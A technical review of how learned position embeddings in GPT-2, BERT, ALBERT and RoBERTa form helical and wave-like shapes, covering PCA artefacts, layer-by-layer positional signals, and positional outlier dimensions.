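Wennberg and Henter's Fourier analysis covers only ALBERT-base-v2, so the evidence that BERT also combines several rotations comes partly from other work. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2023) averaged the residual stream over thousands of texts to isolate the part that depends on position. Plots of the top two components show a more complicated circular shape for BERT than for GPT-2. They also computed the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, and equals 2 for a flat circle. At the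 input, the stable rank was 2.05 for GPT-2 and 9.19 for BERT, so BERT's strongest direction holds only about 11% of its positional variance. BERT's positional pattern also contained more high-frequency variation. These measurements are consistent with a mixture of many rotations, but they don't identify the individual frequencies as the ALBERT analysis does.

The complexity may depend on what else the model uses to represent position. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained small BERT-like models from scratch. When the model added position embeddings to token vectors, as BERT does, the top two components explained 23.4% of the positional variance and consisted mostly of fast waves. When the model kept position in a separate stream of 48 numbers, two components explained 94.1%, and both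 were slow waves. The second model also added a learned bonus to its attention scores for each range of distances between tokens, so its position embeddings no longer had to distinguish neighbours. The bonus may therefore explain the simpler shape just as well as the separation does.

Wennberg and Henter's 2024 study analysed only the input embeddings and did not test how attention uses them. Their 2021 paper offers some evidence on this for ALBERT-base-v2. They replaced every token vector with the vocabulary average and computed the attention scores of the 12 heads in layer 0. The scores depended mainly on the distance between positions, with peaks at short distances in several heads and little response to position in others. The query and key matrices thus preserve the distance pattern of the embeddings, at least for an average token. They did not alter any of the rotations to see whether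 the model's predictions would change.

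## Why training might produce a helix

Nothing in GPT-2's design imposes a helix. The position matrix starts as random numbers, and training changes its rows only to lower the prediction error. Three explanations for the helix are possible, and all could be partly true. One is that it lets an attention head attend a fixed distance back using the same matrices at every position. Another is that the curve through a thousand well-separated vectors has to bend if they are to stay near the origin, and layer normalisation favours keeping them there. The third is that PCA turns almost any smooth sequence of vectors into waves, so part of the shape may come from the plotting method.

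### Looking a fixed distance back

On the ideal helix p(t) = (r cos ωt, r sin ωt, ct), moving k positions along gives

r cos ω(t + k) = cos ωk · (r cos ωt) − sin ωk · (r sin ωt)

r sin ω(t + k) = sin ωk · (r cos ωt) + cos ωk · (r sin ωt)

c(t + k) = ct + ck

The first two lines describe a rotation by the angle ωk, and the third adds a constant. None of the coefficients depends on t, so the same rotation and translation take position 10 to position 13 and position 500 to position 503.

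An attention head can exploit this with one fixed matrix. The position-position part of its score is pᵢ·(Mpⱼ), where M = QᵀK combines the query and key matrices. If M rotates the two circular coordinates by ωk and deletes the third, the score is

r² cos ω(i − j − k)

which is largest at j = i − k, wherever i is. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* raises the question of whether such a model turns keys forward or queries back. The two are equivalent, because the score depends only on M.

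In the made-up helix with r = 1 and 100 positions per turn, a head that looks one position back gives position i − 1 a score of 1 and its neighbours i and i − 2 a score of 0.998. To separate them by about 4 points before the softmax, M has to multiply the scores by 2,000. Position i − 101, one full turn further back, still ties with i − 1, but the helix's advance along its axis can break that tie. If the head's query bias adds 0.04 points per position along the axis, i − 101 falls 4 points behind i − 1, while the lead of i − 1 over i shrinks by only 0.04.

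A straight line also has the shift property, and more simply, since moving k places along it always adds the same vector. The shift property alone therefore can't explain the curl, an objection raised in the discussion under Yedidia's post. But attention compares vectors by dot product, and on a line pⱼ = b + ja the score for a fixed query q is q·b + j(q·a). This score rises or falls steadily with j, so its maximum is always at one end of the allowed range. With a causal mask, an attention head using these scores could favour the current token or the first one, but never the token just before the current one. On a circle all the keys have the same length, so the key with the largest dot product is the one closest in direction to the query, and that key can be at any position.

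The need to look back could therefore explain why training produces rotations rather than a line, but not why it produces a single rotation with a steady advance rather than several rotations. The separate circles in ALBERT-base-v2 would work equally well, as would the fixed sines and cosines of the original transformer. Faster rotations would even need less amplification to separate neighbouring positions.

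Wennberg and Henter tested in 2021 whether a model benefits from scores that depend only on distance. They added to each attention score of ALBERT-base-v2 a learned function of the distance d = j − i,

f(d) = Σₛ aₛ exp(−|bₛ|(d − cₛ)²)

This function is a sum of up to five bumps, each with its own height, width and centre. With five bumps and a separate function for every head in every layer, the functions have 2,160 parameters in total, compared with 65,536 in ALBERT's position matrix.

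With the ordinary position embeddings still in place, the five-bump version improved scores on seven of eight GLUE tasks, mostly by a point or less. Wennberg and Henter also replaced all the position embeddings with their average, which left the model unable to use word order. It then scored 78.8 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the distance function raised the score to 81.6, compared with 83.8 for the unmodified model. The remaining gap may be due to pretraining, since the model had learned its other weights with ordinary position embeddings. The experiment shows that distance alone carries much of the useful information in ALBERT, but it did not change the shape of the embeddings.

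### Keeping a long curve near the origin

Suppose neighbouring positions must be at least some minimum distance apart. On the made-up helix that distance is 0.063. A straight line with the same spacing would be 64 units long, so its ends would lie 32 units from the centre, compared with only 1.43 for the ends of the helix, because most of the helix's length goes into circling. If anything in training discourages long vectors, the curve has to bend, and the only way to bend while keeping every shift the same is to circle, with or without also advancing along an axis.

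Layer normalisation is the likeliest reason for GPT-2 to avoid long position embeddings. If a vector's length were the only record of position, dividing the vector by its length would erase the record completely. In GPT-2 the token vector is part of the sum too, so some information survives, but less and less of it as the positional part grows. Let every token vector have length 1, and let position i add a vector of length 0.1i in one fixed direction at right angles to it. After normalisation, the positional part is

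0.1i / √(1 + 0.01i²)

The position's share of the vector grows by 0.033 between positions 10 and 11, but by only 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101. The token's share falls from 0.71 at position 10 to 0.10 at position 100, so the model would lose information about the token as well as its position. Smaller steps would delay this but make neighbouring early positions harder to tell apart.

A line that passes to one side of the origin works somewhat better. Normalisation bends it into an arc, so an attention head can pick out a position in the middle. But the arc covers less than half a circle and its points get closer together towards the ends, so no single rotation moves every position by the same number of places.

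*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* makes a similar argument for a small model whose position embeddings form a helix. The dot product between two position embeddings first falls with the distance between them, then oscillates. The post reasons that neighbouring embeddings must keep a roughly constant difference while all of them stay recognisable as position embeddings, so the similarity must at some point stop falling and rise again. Position 0 is again an exception because its dot products with neighbouring positions are weakly negative, while those between other neighbours are positive. The post presumes that the helix helps the heads attend to earlier positions, but does not test this by altering the embeddings.

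Limited dimensions can force a curve to bend even without a limit on length. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy model with 150 unit vectors arranged in a loop, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to the rest. This arrangement needs many dimensions, and keeping only the best five made the similarities ripple. Vectors a little further apart became negatively similar, and vectors beyond those became positively similar again. Oscillating similarity can therefore be a by-product of fitting many distinguishable positions into a few dimensions. GPT-2's position matrix is somewhat constrained in this way, since it shares 768 dimensions with the token vectors and mostly keeps to directions where the token vectors extend least.

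If these arguments are right, position embeddings should curl more tightly in a model trained with a penalty on long ones, and less in a model without layer normalisation. The normalisation argument was a conjecture in the discussion under Yedidia's post, and no one there ran such a comparison.

### Waves that PCA produces by itself

PCA can produce oscillating components from data in which nothing oscillates. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) gives a simple case from neuroscience. Every neuron responds with the same single bump of activity z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and starts slightly early or late, by a time τᵢ. For small shifts,

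aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

The first principal component is the bump, the second is close to its slope z′(t), which is positive and then negative, and the third is close to the slope of that slope. The components look like waves of increasing frequency, although each neuron's activity rose and fell only once. In GPT-2, the 768 columns of the position matrix correspond to the neurons, and position corresponds to time.

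The neuroscientist Michael Shinn named the effect in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on that paper, explains that PCA of smooth signals behaves much like a Fourier analysis that keeps the low frequencies. Very different datasets can therefore have similar components. Dyer and Kording add that jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to find rotations, has shown apparent rotations in data that contained none.

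A random walk, which has no rotation in it, comes close to the most quoted number about GPT-2's helix, the 90% of variance in three directions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that moves by an independent random step each time. They proved that when the walk is long and the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, its coordinate along the k-th principal component is proportional to

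cos(πkt/n)

where n is the number of steps. That component explains a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which comes to 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three, or 83% in total. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely. GPT-2 has fewer dimensions than positions, so the formula applies only loosely, but it shows that a random walk can put nearly as much variance into three directions as GPT-2 small does.

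A random walk can also produce vectors of nearly constant length, like GPT-2's position embeddings after the first hundred. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied a walk in which each step first pulls the point back towards the origin by a fraction α of its distance. In many dimensions, the walk moves outward until the pull balances the random steps, then stays at a nearly constant distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths from the origin, or about 7 when α = 0.01. From then on, the similarity between two points depends only on how many steps separate them, and PCA again gives waves. So a sequence can have nearly constant lengths, similarity that depends on separation, and wavy components without containing any rotation.

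In *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, Halvdansson (2025) trained an 89-million-parameter model with 256 positions on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and took snapshots of its position embeddings. Training produced smoothness of this general kind, with nearby positions becoming more alike over time, but Halvdansson reports no helix. Halvdansson also proves that if the vectors have length 1, a cosine similarity of at least 1 − Cd between positions d apart is equivalent to a squared distance of at most 2Cd between their vectors. A random walk can satisfy that bound, since its squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps.

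Distances between the original vectors, measured without PCA, can separate the cases:

| Measurement | Ideal helix | Free random walk | Tethered random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance when a short gap doubles | Quadruples | Doubles | Roughly doubles |
| Distance over long gaps | Rises and falls with every turn | Keeps growing | Levels off |
| Leading principal components | Two waves with the same period and equal variance, plus a steady advance | Waves of ½, 1 and 1½ cycles with 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance | Waves of rising frequency and falling variance |

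A smoothed random walk would also quadruple its squared distance over short gaps, so the long gaps are more informative. Vectors on a helix come close together again after each full turn, which neither kind of walk does systematically. Luo and Love's measurements of cosine similarity, which did not use PCA, show a strong and regular oscillation in every size of GPT-2, and this is good evidence that the turning is real.

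A formal control would generate many artificial position matrices with the same short-range smoothness as GPT-2's but no rotation, run PCA on each, and count how often two leading components match each other in period and variance as closely as GPT-2's do. Allen and Smith (1996) apply the same principle to climate records in *Monte Carlo SSA*, comparing apparent oscillations with those that slowly varying random noise produces under the same analysis. Shuffling the order of the positions would be too weak a control because it destroys the smoothness along with any rotation, so even a random walk, which has no rotation, would pass.

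### Circles from the statistics of text

Two papers from 2026 derive circular representations from training data. They study the vectors of words, such as the names of months, but part of the mathematics also applies to position embeddings. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For simple word-embedding models, which learn only from such counts, they prove that this symmetry arranges the month vectors in pairs of sine and cosine waves, and that the slowest pair traces a circle. Vectors from Wikipedia word embeddings and from large language models agreed well with the predicted shapes.

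The circle doesn't depend on the months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues removed all month-month counts from the Wikipedia statistics, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order. Many other words follow the seasons ("ski" appears more with December than with August), and the counts of those words with each month were enough to restore the circle.

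Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other symmetries and apply it to chords in Bach's chorales and to objects in the night sky. They also checked the rotation directly for the months. In the leading plane, the median angle from one month to the next was 31 degrees, close to the 30 degrees of an exact circle of twelve. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 after the months' labels were shuffled. The same angle measurement would be useful for GPT-2, because each position on a helix should advance by a constant angle around the axis.

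Positions have no word counts, but they may have a similar symmetry. If the training blocks start at arbitrary points in a text, the statistical relation between the tokens at positions i and j depends only on j − i. Positions don't wrap round as months do, so they are more like historical years, for which Karkada and colleagues derive waves that do not come in matched pairs. They assume that the association between two years falls exponentially with the time between them. Similarity falls the same way in a tethered random walk, so the two theories give the same kind of curve. Symmetry in the text can therefore explain why position embeddings are smooth and wavy. But a steady fall in similarity always gives the slowest waves the most variance, so it would not explain why one faster rotation seems to stand out in GPT-2's embeddings.

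### Experiments on a similar curve

The idea that models use curved representations to compare positions has the best experimental support, but the evidence comes from a different model and concerns a different quantity. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in text with a fixed line width, which requires it to track the number of characters in the current line. They averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, and six principal components captured 95% of the variance in these averages. In the first three components, the averages form a curve much like a helix.

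The model computes this count as it processes the text, whereas GPT-2 looks up its position embeddings in a table. But the attention heads use the curve much as the look-back argument predicts. One curve represents the current character count and another represents the line width. In certain heads, the combined query-key matrix rotates one curve onto the other with a fixed offset, so attention is strong when the count is a particular distance short of the line width. Together, several heads with different offsets estimate the remaining space precisely.

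Gurnee and colleagues then deleted the main directions of the character count at one early layer, which made the model's predictions substantially worse only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they also replaced the count with the average vector for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. These results are hard to attribute to PCA, because PCA only chose the directions, and changing the vectors along them altered the model's behaviour in the specific way the interpretation predicts.

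The experiments don't show that the curve has to be a helix. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally*, a post from October 2025, describes a mechanism that works on almost any smooth curve. Attention heads pass the difference between two nearby points on the curve to an MLP. Each pair of neurons in the MLP responds only to points near its own stretch of the curve. That stretch is almost straight, so the difference between two points is proportional to the distance along it. Subtracting one neuron's output from the other's cancels what they have in common and leaves the distance.

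The mechanism fails if the curve passes close to itself, because a pair would then respond to two separate stretches. Tightly packed turns of a helix would therefore be a disadvantage. The post reports that GPT-2 appears to use something similar to measure how far apart two copies of a token are, but gives no measurements. The mechanism can't be a general reason for the helix, because the two-layer model forms one without any MLPs.

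## How the positional signal changes in later layers of GPT-2

By layer 4, an attention head in GPT-2 receives the original position embedding mixed with whatever earlier layers have added in response to position. Studying this mixture requires separating the part of the residual stream that depends on position from the part that depends on the words.

### Two ways to isolate position

Yedidia gave GPT-2 small a single token repeated 1,024 times ("hello hello hello" and so on), recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtracted the average over positions. Since the token is the same everywhere, the remaining differences must come from position. Yedidia calls the resulting vectors the extended positional embeddings. Before layer 0, they are the position matrix with its average removed. At later layers, they were almost the same whichever token Yedidia repeated.

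This prompt is very unlike ordinary text. Some of GPT-2's heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, for example, and here every earlier token is a copy. Song and Zhong instead average over thousands of real texts. Write h_{c,t} for the stream at position t of text c, at some fixed layer. They split it into four parts:

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions. The term pos_t is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ, and ctx_c is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The last term is the remainder.

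Suppose one coordinate of the stream has the values 1 and 5 at the two positions of text A, and 3 and 11 at the two positions of text B. Then μ is 5, the two values of pos are −3 and 3, and the two values of ctx are −2 and 2. The remainders are 1 and −1 for text A, and −1 and 1 for text B. They arise because the coordinate rises by 4 in text A and by 8 in text B, while pos captures only the average rise of 6. The method therefore misses any effect of position that varies with the text. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the remainder is not negligible.

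They left out position 0 because the attention it attracts distorts the measurements. They used sequences of 512 tokens, half of GPT-2's maximum. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) later applied a similar split to queries, keys and values as well as to the output of each layer.

### A different helix in nearly the same directions

The extended positional embeddings at layer 2 also form a helix, but it did not coincide with the helix in the position matrix when Yedidia plotted both on the same axes. The layer-2 vectors had about a third as many entries far from zero as those in the position matrix, which Yedidia could not explain.

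The two helices nevertheless lie in almost the same three-dimensional subspace. Yedidia compared the three leading directions of each set using canonical angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The three angles were 8, 9 and 10 degrees. The angles between two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would nearly always be above 80 degrees.

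Song and Zhong report an apparently opposite result, that GPT-2's embeddings are nearly orthogonal between layer 0 and layer 1. They conclude that the residual connections can't explain why the positional curve looks similar from layer to layer. But they compared whole hidden states, for a sequence of 512 random tokens, so their result reflects everything in the residual stream, not just position.

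In the same test, the average length of the hidden states grew by a factor of 10.92 over layer 0. If the layer adds a vector at right angles to its input x, then the cosine between x and the result is

1 / 10.92 ≈ 0.09

even though the result still contains all of x. A cosine near zero therefore shows that layer 0 adds something much larger than its input. It doesn't show that the original positional information has disappeared, or that the residual connections play no part in preserving the curve.

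Canonical angles also ignore where each position lies within the subspace. If a circle turns by 90 degrees in its own plane, every vector ends up at right angles to its original direction, but the plane doesn't change, so both canonical angles are zero. Yedidia's small angles and Song and Zhong's near-orthogonality are therefore compatible. The first two layers add a great deal to the residual stream and move the positions along or around the curve, while the largest differences between positions stay in nearly the original directions. As a result, the subspace computed from the position matrix approximates the positional subspace at layer 2 well, but the embedding of a single position, such as 137, poorly predicts how that position is represented there.

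### Size and shape through the layers

Song and Zhong measured their positional averages at every layer. The estimated rank in the table below is the number of directions that stand out from noise. The stable rank is 2 for a flat circle and higher when the variance is spread over more directions. The relative norm compares the strongest direction of the positional averages with the strongest direction of the whole stream, after subtracting μ.

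| Point in GPT-2 small | Estimated rank, web text | Stable rank, web text | Relative norm, web text | Relative norm, program code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering layer 0 | 15 | 2.05 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Entering layer 1 | 13 | 1.92 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Entering layer 4 | 13 | 1.88 | 0.986 | 0.812 |
| Entering layer 8 | 10 | 1.91 | 0.974 | 0.489 |
| Entering layer 10 | 9 | 2.02 | 0.631 | 0.386 |
| Entering layer 11 | 9 | 2.24 | 0.480 | 0.303 |
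| After layer 11 | 12 | 1.49 | 0.075 | 0.123 |

The shape of GPT-2's positional signal changes little through most of the network. Two directions hold most of the positional variance, and about ten more hold smaller amounts. BERT's positional averages, by contrast, become simpler with depth. Their stable rank on web text falls from 9.19 at the input to 2.15 at the end, so the many rotations in BERT's position matrix are replaced by a much flatter shape.

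The relative norm compares position with the strongest direction of variation in the stream, not with the total variance, so a value of 0.98 doesn't mean that the stream is 98% position. Suppose position has a variance of 4 along a single direction, while content has a variance of 1 along each of 96 others. The relative norm is 1 because the strongest direction is entirely positional, yet position accounts for only 4% of the total variance. The table shows that no single kind of content varies as strongly as position in the early layers, but content could still make up most of the stream.

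The positional averages are also smooth, meaning that the similarity between two positions changes gradually as either one moves. Song and Zhong put the cosine similarities into a square table and split it into waves with a discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. The lowest three frequencies in each direction accounted for 95.4% of the total, and the lowest ten for 99.7%. Song and Zhong also prove that smoothness guarantees this concentration at low frequencies. If the m-th differences of the table stay bounded, k low-frequency waves reproduce it with an error of at most a constant divided by (8k)^m. For m = 2, doubling the number of waves cuts the bound to a quarter. Low rank and low frequency follow from smoothness, much as PCA turns any smooth sequence into waves, so they aren't separate evidence for a helix.

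Training on language seems to matter for the smoothness. When Song and Zhong trained a small four-layer transformer on written-out additions, the lowest ten frequencies accounted for only about half of the total, and the similarity table had visible breaks. Neighbouring positions in an addition can have quite different roles, such as a digit next to an equals sign, but in running text they rarely do.

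The evidence that position stays separate from context is less clear. Averaged over GPT-2's layers, the cosine between pos and ctx vectors was 0.051 on web text, and Song and Zhong give a random baseline of about 0.1. However, they describe the 0.051 as an average over pairs in one place and as a maximum in another. It would be remarkably low for a maximum but ordinary for an average, since random directions in 768 dimensions typically give about 0.04. The ctx vectors also describe whole texts, so the comparison leaves out individual words. Yedidia found that token vectors and other material leak substantially into the directions of the extended positional embeddings, so a head that reads those directions also picks up some content.

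Heads in later layers have weights that match the positional averages. For many heads in layer 6, Song and Zhong found that the largest off-diagonal entries of the combined query-key matrix involve only about 20 leading positional directions. They also computed the position-position part of the attention score for every head in the model. In more than 43% of heads, this part was highest at the current position for over 80% of positions. Because the scores are smooth, these heads also favour nearby tokens.

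The positional part of the stream becomes less prominent in the last few layers. On web text, its strongest direction ends up with less than 1% of the variance of the stream's strongest direction (0.075 squared). Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position there, because the final vectors only have to predict the next token. The decline begins much earlier on program code, so it depends on the text as well as the layer. This variance ratio can also fall without any layer erasing position, if other parts of the stream grow faster.

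### How masked attention writes position

Attention in the early layers can create a new positional curve because the causal mask gives each position a different set of tokens to attend to. Yedidia's explanation of the extended positional embeddings is that some early heads attend roughly evenly to all earlier tokens and write the result into the stream. On a prompt with one repeated token t, and leaving aside the scale factor from normalisation, such a head outputs

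V(t + (p₀ + p₁ + … + pᵢ)/(i + 1))

where V is the matrix that turns a token's stream into what the head passes on. The output depends on the running average of the position embeddings. On an ideal helix with radius r, turning rate ω and advance c, that average is approximately

(r sin(ωi)/(ωi), r(1 − cos(ωi))/(ωi), ci/2)

The third coordinate advances at half the original speed, while the circular part spirals inwards. With 100 positions per turn, the circular part has length 0.90r after 25 positions, 0.64r after 50, and zero after 100. Without the mask, the head would average over all positions and give the same output everywhere. The mask therefore lets a head turn one positional curve into another, and adding the new curve to the original gives a third.

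In Yedidia's test, the causal mask can't create a positional signal by itself. Without position embeddings, GPT-2 would produce identical vectors at every position in a prompt of identical tokens, because the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. All the positional information in the extended positional embeddings therefore comes from the position matrix, although the mask has reshaped it. In ordinary text the tokens differ, so attention heads can also get position from the mask alone.

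Song and Zhong's figures for Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding and has no position vectors at its input, suggest that this happens in practice. On web text, the relative norm of its positional averages rises from 0.038 at the input, where it can only reflect incomplete averaging, to 0.146 after the first layer. In BLOOM, which marks position by lowering attention scores in proportion to distance, it rises from 0.012 to 0.138. Attention must have added the extra positional information in both models, and the causal mask probably made this possible.

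### Heads that write position again

In GPT-2 small, the output of a few early heads varies with position and almost nothing else. Adler, Byers and Crovella found these heads by building a baseline for each of the model's 144 heads (*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, 2026). The baseline predicts a head's output from which tokens are present, using the average attention from each kind of token to each other kind, and ignores their order. Five of the seven heads that differed most from their baselines were positional. Four are in layer 1 (L1H2, L1H3, L1H8 and L1H10, where L1H2 means head 2 of layer 1), and the fifth is L2H7.

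To measure how much a head's output depends on position, Adler and colleagues took the output at each token and subtracted the head's average output for that kind of token. They then fitted the remainder with a smooth function of position, with a constant, a linear term, a squared term and four pairs of sines and cosines. Position explained 90% to 99% of the remaining variance in the five heads.

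They chose this measure over a probe because a probe can decode position even when position accounts for very little of the variance. If a head's output had a variance of 1 along a positional direction and 99 spread over unrelated ones, a linear probe could read the position perfectly, although position would make up only 1% of the variance. GPT-2's head L2H1 is somewhat like this. A regression recovers position from it with an R² of 0.56 (where 1 would be perfect), yet at most 4% of the variance in its output is a linear function of the position embeddings, compared with about 61% to 67% in the five positional heads.

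Three of the five heads attend mostly to the beginning-of-text token at position 0. The vector they retrieve from it is always the same, so it contains no information about the current token's position. But the amount of attention varies with that position, because the query contains the current token's position embedding. A linear function of that embedding predicts the amount with an R² between 0.91 and 0.996. Each head therefore writes a fixed vector scaled by an amount that depends on the current position, plus smaller contributions from nearby tokens. Adler and colleagues describe the heads in their main text as moving the position of the attended token, but their detailed analysis shows that these three write information about the current token's position instead.

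The five heads write position mostly in new directions. Over positions 8 to 191, ten principal components capture 99.8% of the variance in the position matrix, but only 0.2% to 18.8% of each head's positional output lies in those ten directions. The output is 0.97 to 1.90 times as large as the original embeddings. It again forms a smooth curve in two dimensions, with one coordinate changing steadily and the other tracing an arc.

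That seems at first to conflict with the small angles Yedidia found, because the four layer-1 heads have already written to the residual stream by layer 2. Layer 0 has probably enlarged the positional signal in its original directions by then, so additions the size of the input embeddings barely tilt the three leading directions. This fits Song and Zhong's plots, in which the scale of the positional components grows sharply from layer to layer. The inputs also differed. Yedidia used repeated tokens at all 1,024 positions, while Adler and colleagues used web text, and neither made both measurements on the same data.

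Adler and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the second positional signal. They removed a 20-dimensional positional subspace from the outputs of the five heads and left the original position embeddings in the residual stream. The loss rose by 0.0117 nats, or about 1.2% higher perplexity. Removing the same subspace from other layer-1 heads raised the loss by 0.0003 nats, and removing a random subspace of the same size raised it by 0.0011. Attention patterns changed most in layer-2 heads, and the loss rose most for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028 nats. Later heads evidently use the second signal, and the original embeddings don't fully replace it, but the overall effect on prediction is small.

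Adler and colleagues suggest that rewriting position gives later heads a positional signal less mixed with token content, though they label this as interpretation. When they repeated the survey on Google's Gemma-2 2B, they found no early group of positional heads. They attribute this to the model's rotary encoding, which keeps absolute position out of the vectors that heads pass on.

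## Outlier dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa that trace back to position

In BERT and RoBERTa, one or two of the 768 numbers in the hidden vector are extreme for nearly every token. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021) argue in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* that these outlier dimensions come from the position embeddings. If they are right, the position matrix affects later layers in a way that is separate from BERT's periodic components and can distort any measurement of similarity between hidden vectors.

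Luo and colleagues ran sentences from film reviews and Quora questions through both models and collected about 3.6 million vectors per model from all layers. In BERT-base, dimension 557 held the lowest value in 96.6% of the vectors. In RoBERTa-base, dimension 588 held the highest value in every vector, and dimension 77 held the lowest in 88.2%.

The dimension numbers have no meaning in themselves, because a model trained from a different random start has its outliers in other dimensions. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found the outliers of BERT-base-uncased at dimensions 308 and 381. They also noticed that two releases of BERT-base from different repositories have outliers in different dimensions and with opposite signs. Both groups found the outliers of RoBERTa-base at dimensions 77 and 588.

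### From one position embedding to every token

Luo and colleagues looked for the same extremes in the token, segment and position vectors that BERT adds together at its input. Dimension 557 is extreme only in the position vector for position 0. In RoBERTa, row 3 of the position matrix has four outliers, including dimensions 77 and 588. Dimension 588 has the highest value in 99.8% of the rows from row 3 onwards.

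They reason that layer normalisation would remove an extreme value, and that its learned gain and offset then restore it. In each of BERT's first ten layers, dimension 557 has one of the six largest gains in the normalisation after attention. On their account, residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, would then carry the outlier to higher layers.

This account has a gap. Normalisation processes each position separately, so it can't carry anything from position 0 to the token at position 7. A large gain only amplifies a value that is already there. A large offset, on the other hand, creates an outlier at every position without any help from the position embeddings. BERT-base-uncased has offsets like this. In the normalisation that ends layer 0, Kovaleva and colleagues measured an offset of −1.325 for dimension 308, about 13 standard deviations below the average offset,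 and a gain of 0.343, less than half the average. For a normalised value z between −1 and 1, the result

0.343z − 1.325

is between −1.67 and −0.98, so the coordinate is clearly negative wherever the token stands.

The extreme value in BERT's position 0 may not represent position either. As with ALBERT, moving it to the CLS vector would leave every output unchanged. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the link with CLS but point out that RoBERTa's outliers appear in the embeddings of other positions. However, if RoBERTa's dimension 588 has much the same value at every position, it can't distinguish one position from another, and the model could equally well store that value in its token vectors.

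Kovaleva and colleagues set selected weights to zero in the token, segment and position embeddings and in the normalisation that follows. The outliers still appeared in later layers, so the later layers in that version of BERT can produce outliers without receiving them from the input. The test doesn't rule out that position embeddings influenced where the outliers formed during training.

Text Machine Lab's *BERT Busters* (2021), a blog post from Kovaleva's group, responds to Luo and colleagues by attributing the outliers to the normalisation in the embedding layer. Its evidence is a histogram in which the position embeddings cluster around zero, while the normalisation weights include an extreme value at dimension 308. But BERT's position matrix has 512 × 768 = 393,216 entries, so a histogram would hardly reveal one extreme entry at position 0. The explanation also fits poorly with the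 group's own test, in which outliers remained after the researchers zeroed weights in that normalisation.

### Reading position from the outliers

Luo and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer to predict a token's position from its hidden vector. The probe had 768 weights for each of the 300 possible positions. It was almost perfectly accurate in the lowest three layers and less accurate in higher ones. RoBERTa's upper layers retained more positional information than BERT's.

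To find out which coordinates the probe relied on, they computed a contribution score for each:

c(i) = |wᵢ × vᵢ|

Here vᵢ is the value of coordinate i and wᵢ is the probe's weight for it. The score includes the value because a large weight has little effect on a coordinate that is always close to zero. Dimension 557 had the highest score in every layer of BERT, and dimension 588 had the highest score in every layer of RoBERTa.

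The score has the opposite weakness, because it can be high for a coordinate that never changes. Suppose one coordinate is −10 at every position and has a weight of 0.3. Its score is 3, although it contains no information about position. Another coordinate, with a weight of 2, rises steadily from −0.5 to 0.5 along the text. It reveals position, but its score never exceeds 1.

The probe had no bias terms, which normally let a classifier favour common answers regardless of the input. Early positions are much more common than late ones because most sentences are short. A coordinate with a large, constant value can act as the missing bias terms, since its weight can differ for each answer. Luo and colleagues describe the outliers as varying little between vectors, so a high score is weak evidence that they encode position.

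*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) gives better evidence for some connection between outlier dimensions and position. Timkey and van Schijndel studied the few dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and another transformer, XLNet. They found that these dimensions vary more than others and correlate strongly with absolute position. The dimensions also correlate with punctuation, so position is only part of what they reflect.

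### Training without position embeddings

In their most direct test of where the outliers come from, Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base from scratch on English Wikipedia, once with position embeddings and once without. Both runs lasted 200,000 steps with the same settings. In the model with position embeddings, dimension 81 held the highest value in 82.6% of the hidden vectors. No such outliers appeared in the other model, and Luo and colleagues conclude that outliers are directly tied to positional information.

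The model without position embeddings had also barely learned its task. Its perplexity on held-out text was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the model with them. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so without position embeddings it has no information about word order. The outliers could be missing because the model had no position embeddings, or because it never learned to use context well.

Outliers seem to develop during training. Kovaleva and colleagues trained a smaller BERT and saved it every 2,000 steps. The outlying gains and offsets began to move away from their starting values after about 50,000 steps, around the time the training loss began to fall. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) note that the warm-up phase, when the learning rate gradually rises, ended at the same point, so the timing could be a coincidence.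 They examined saved versions of a full-size BERT and found that removing the outliers caused damage only in versions trained for more than 80,000 steps.

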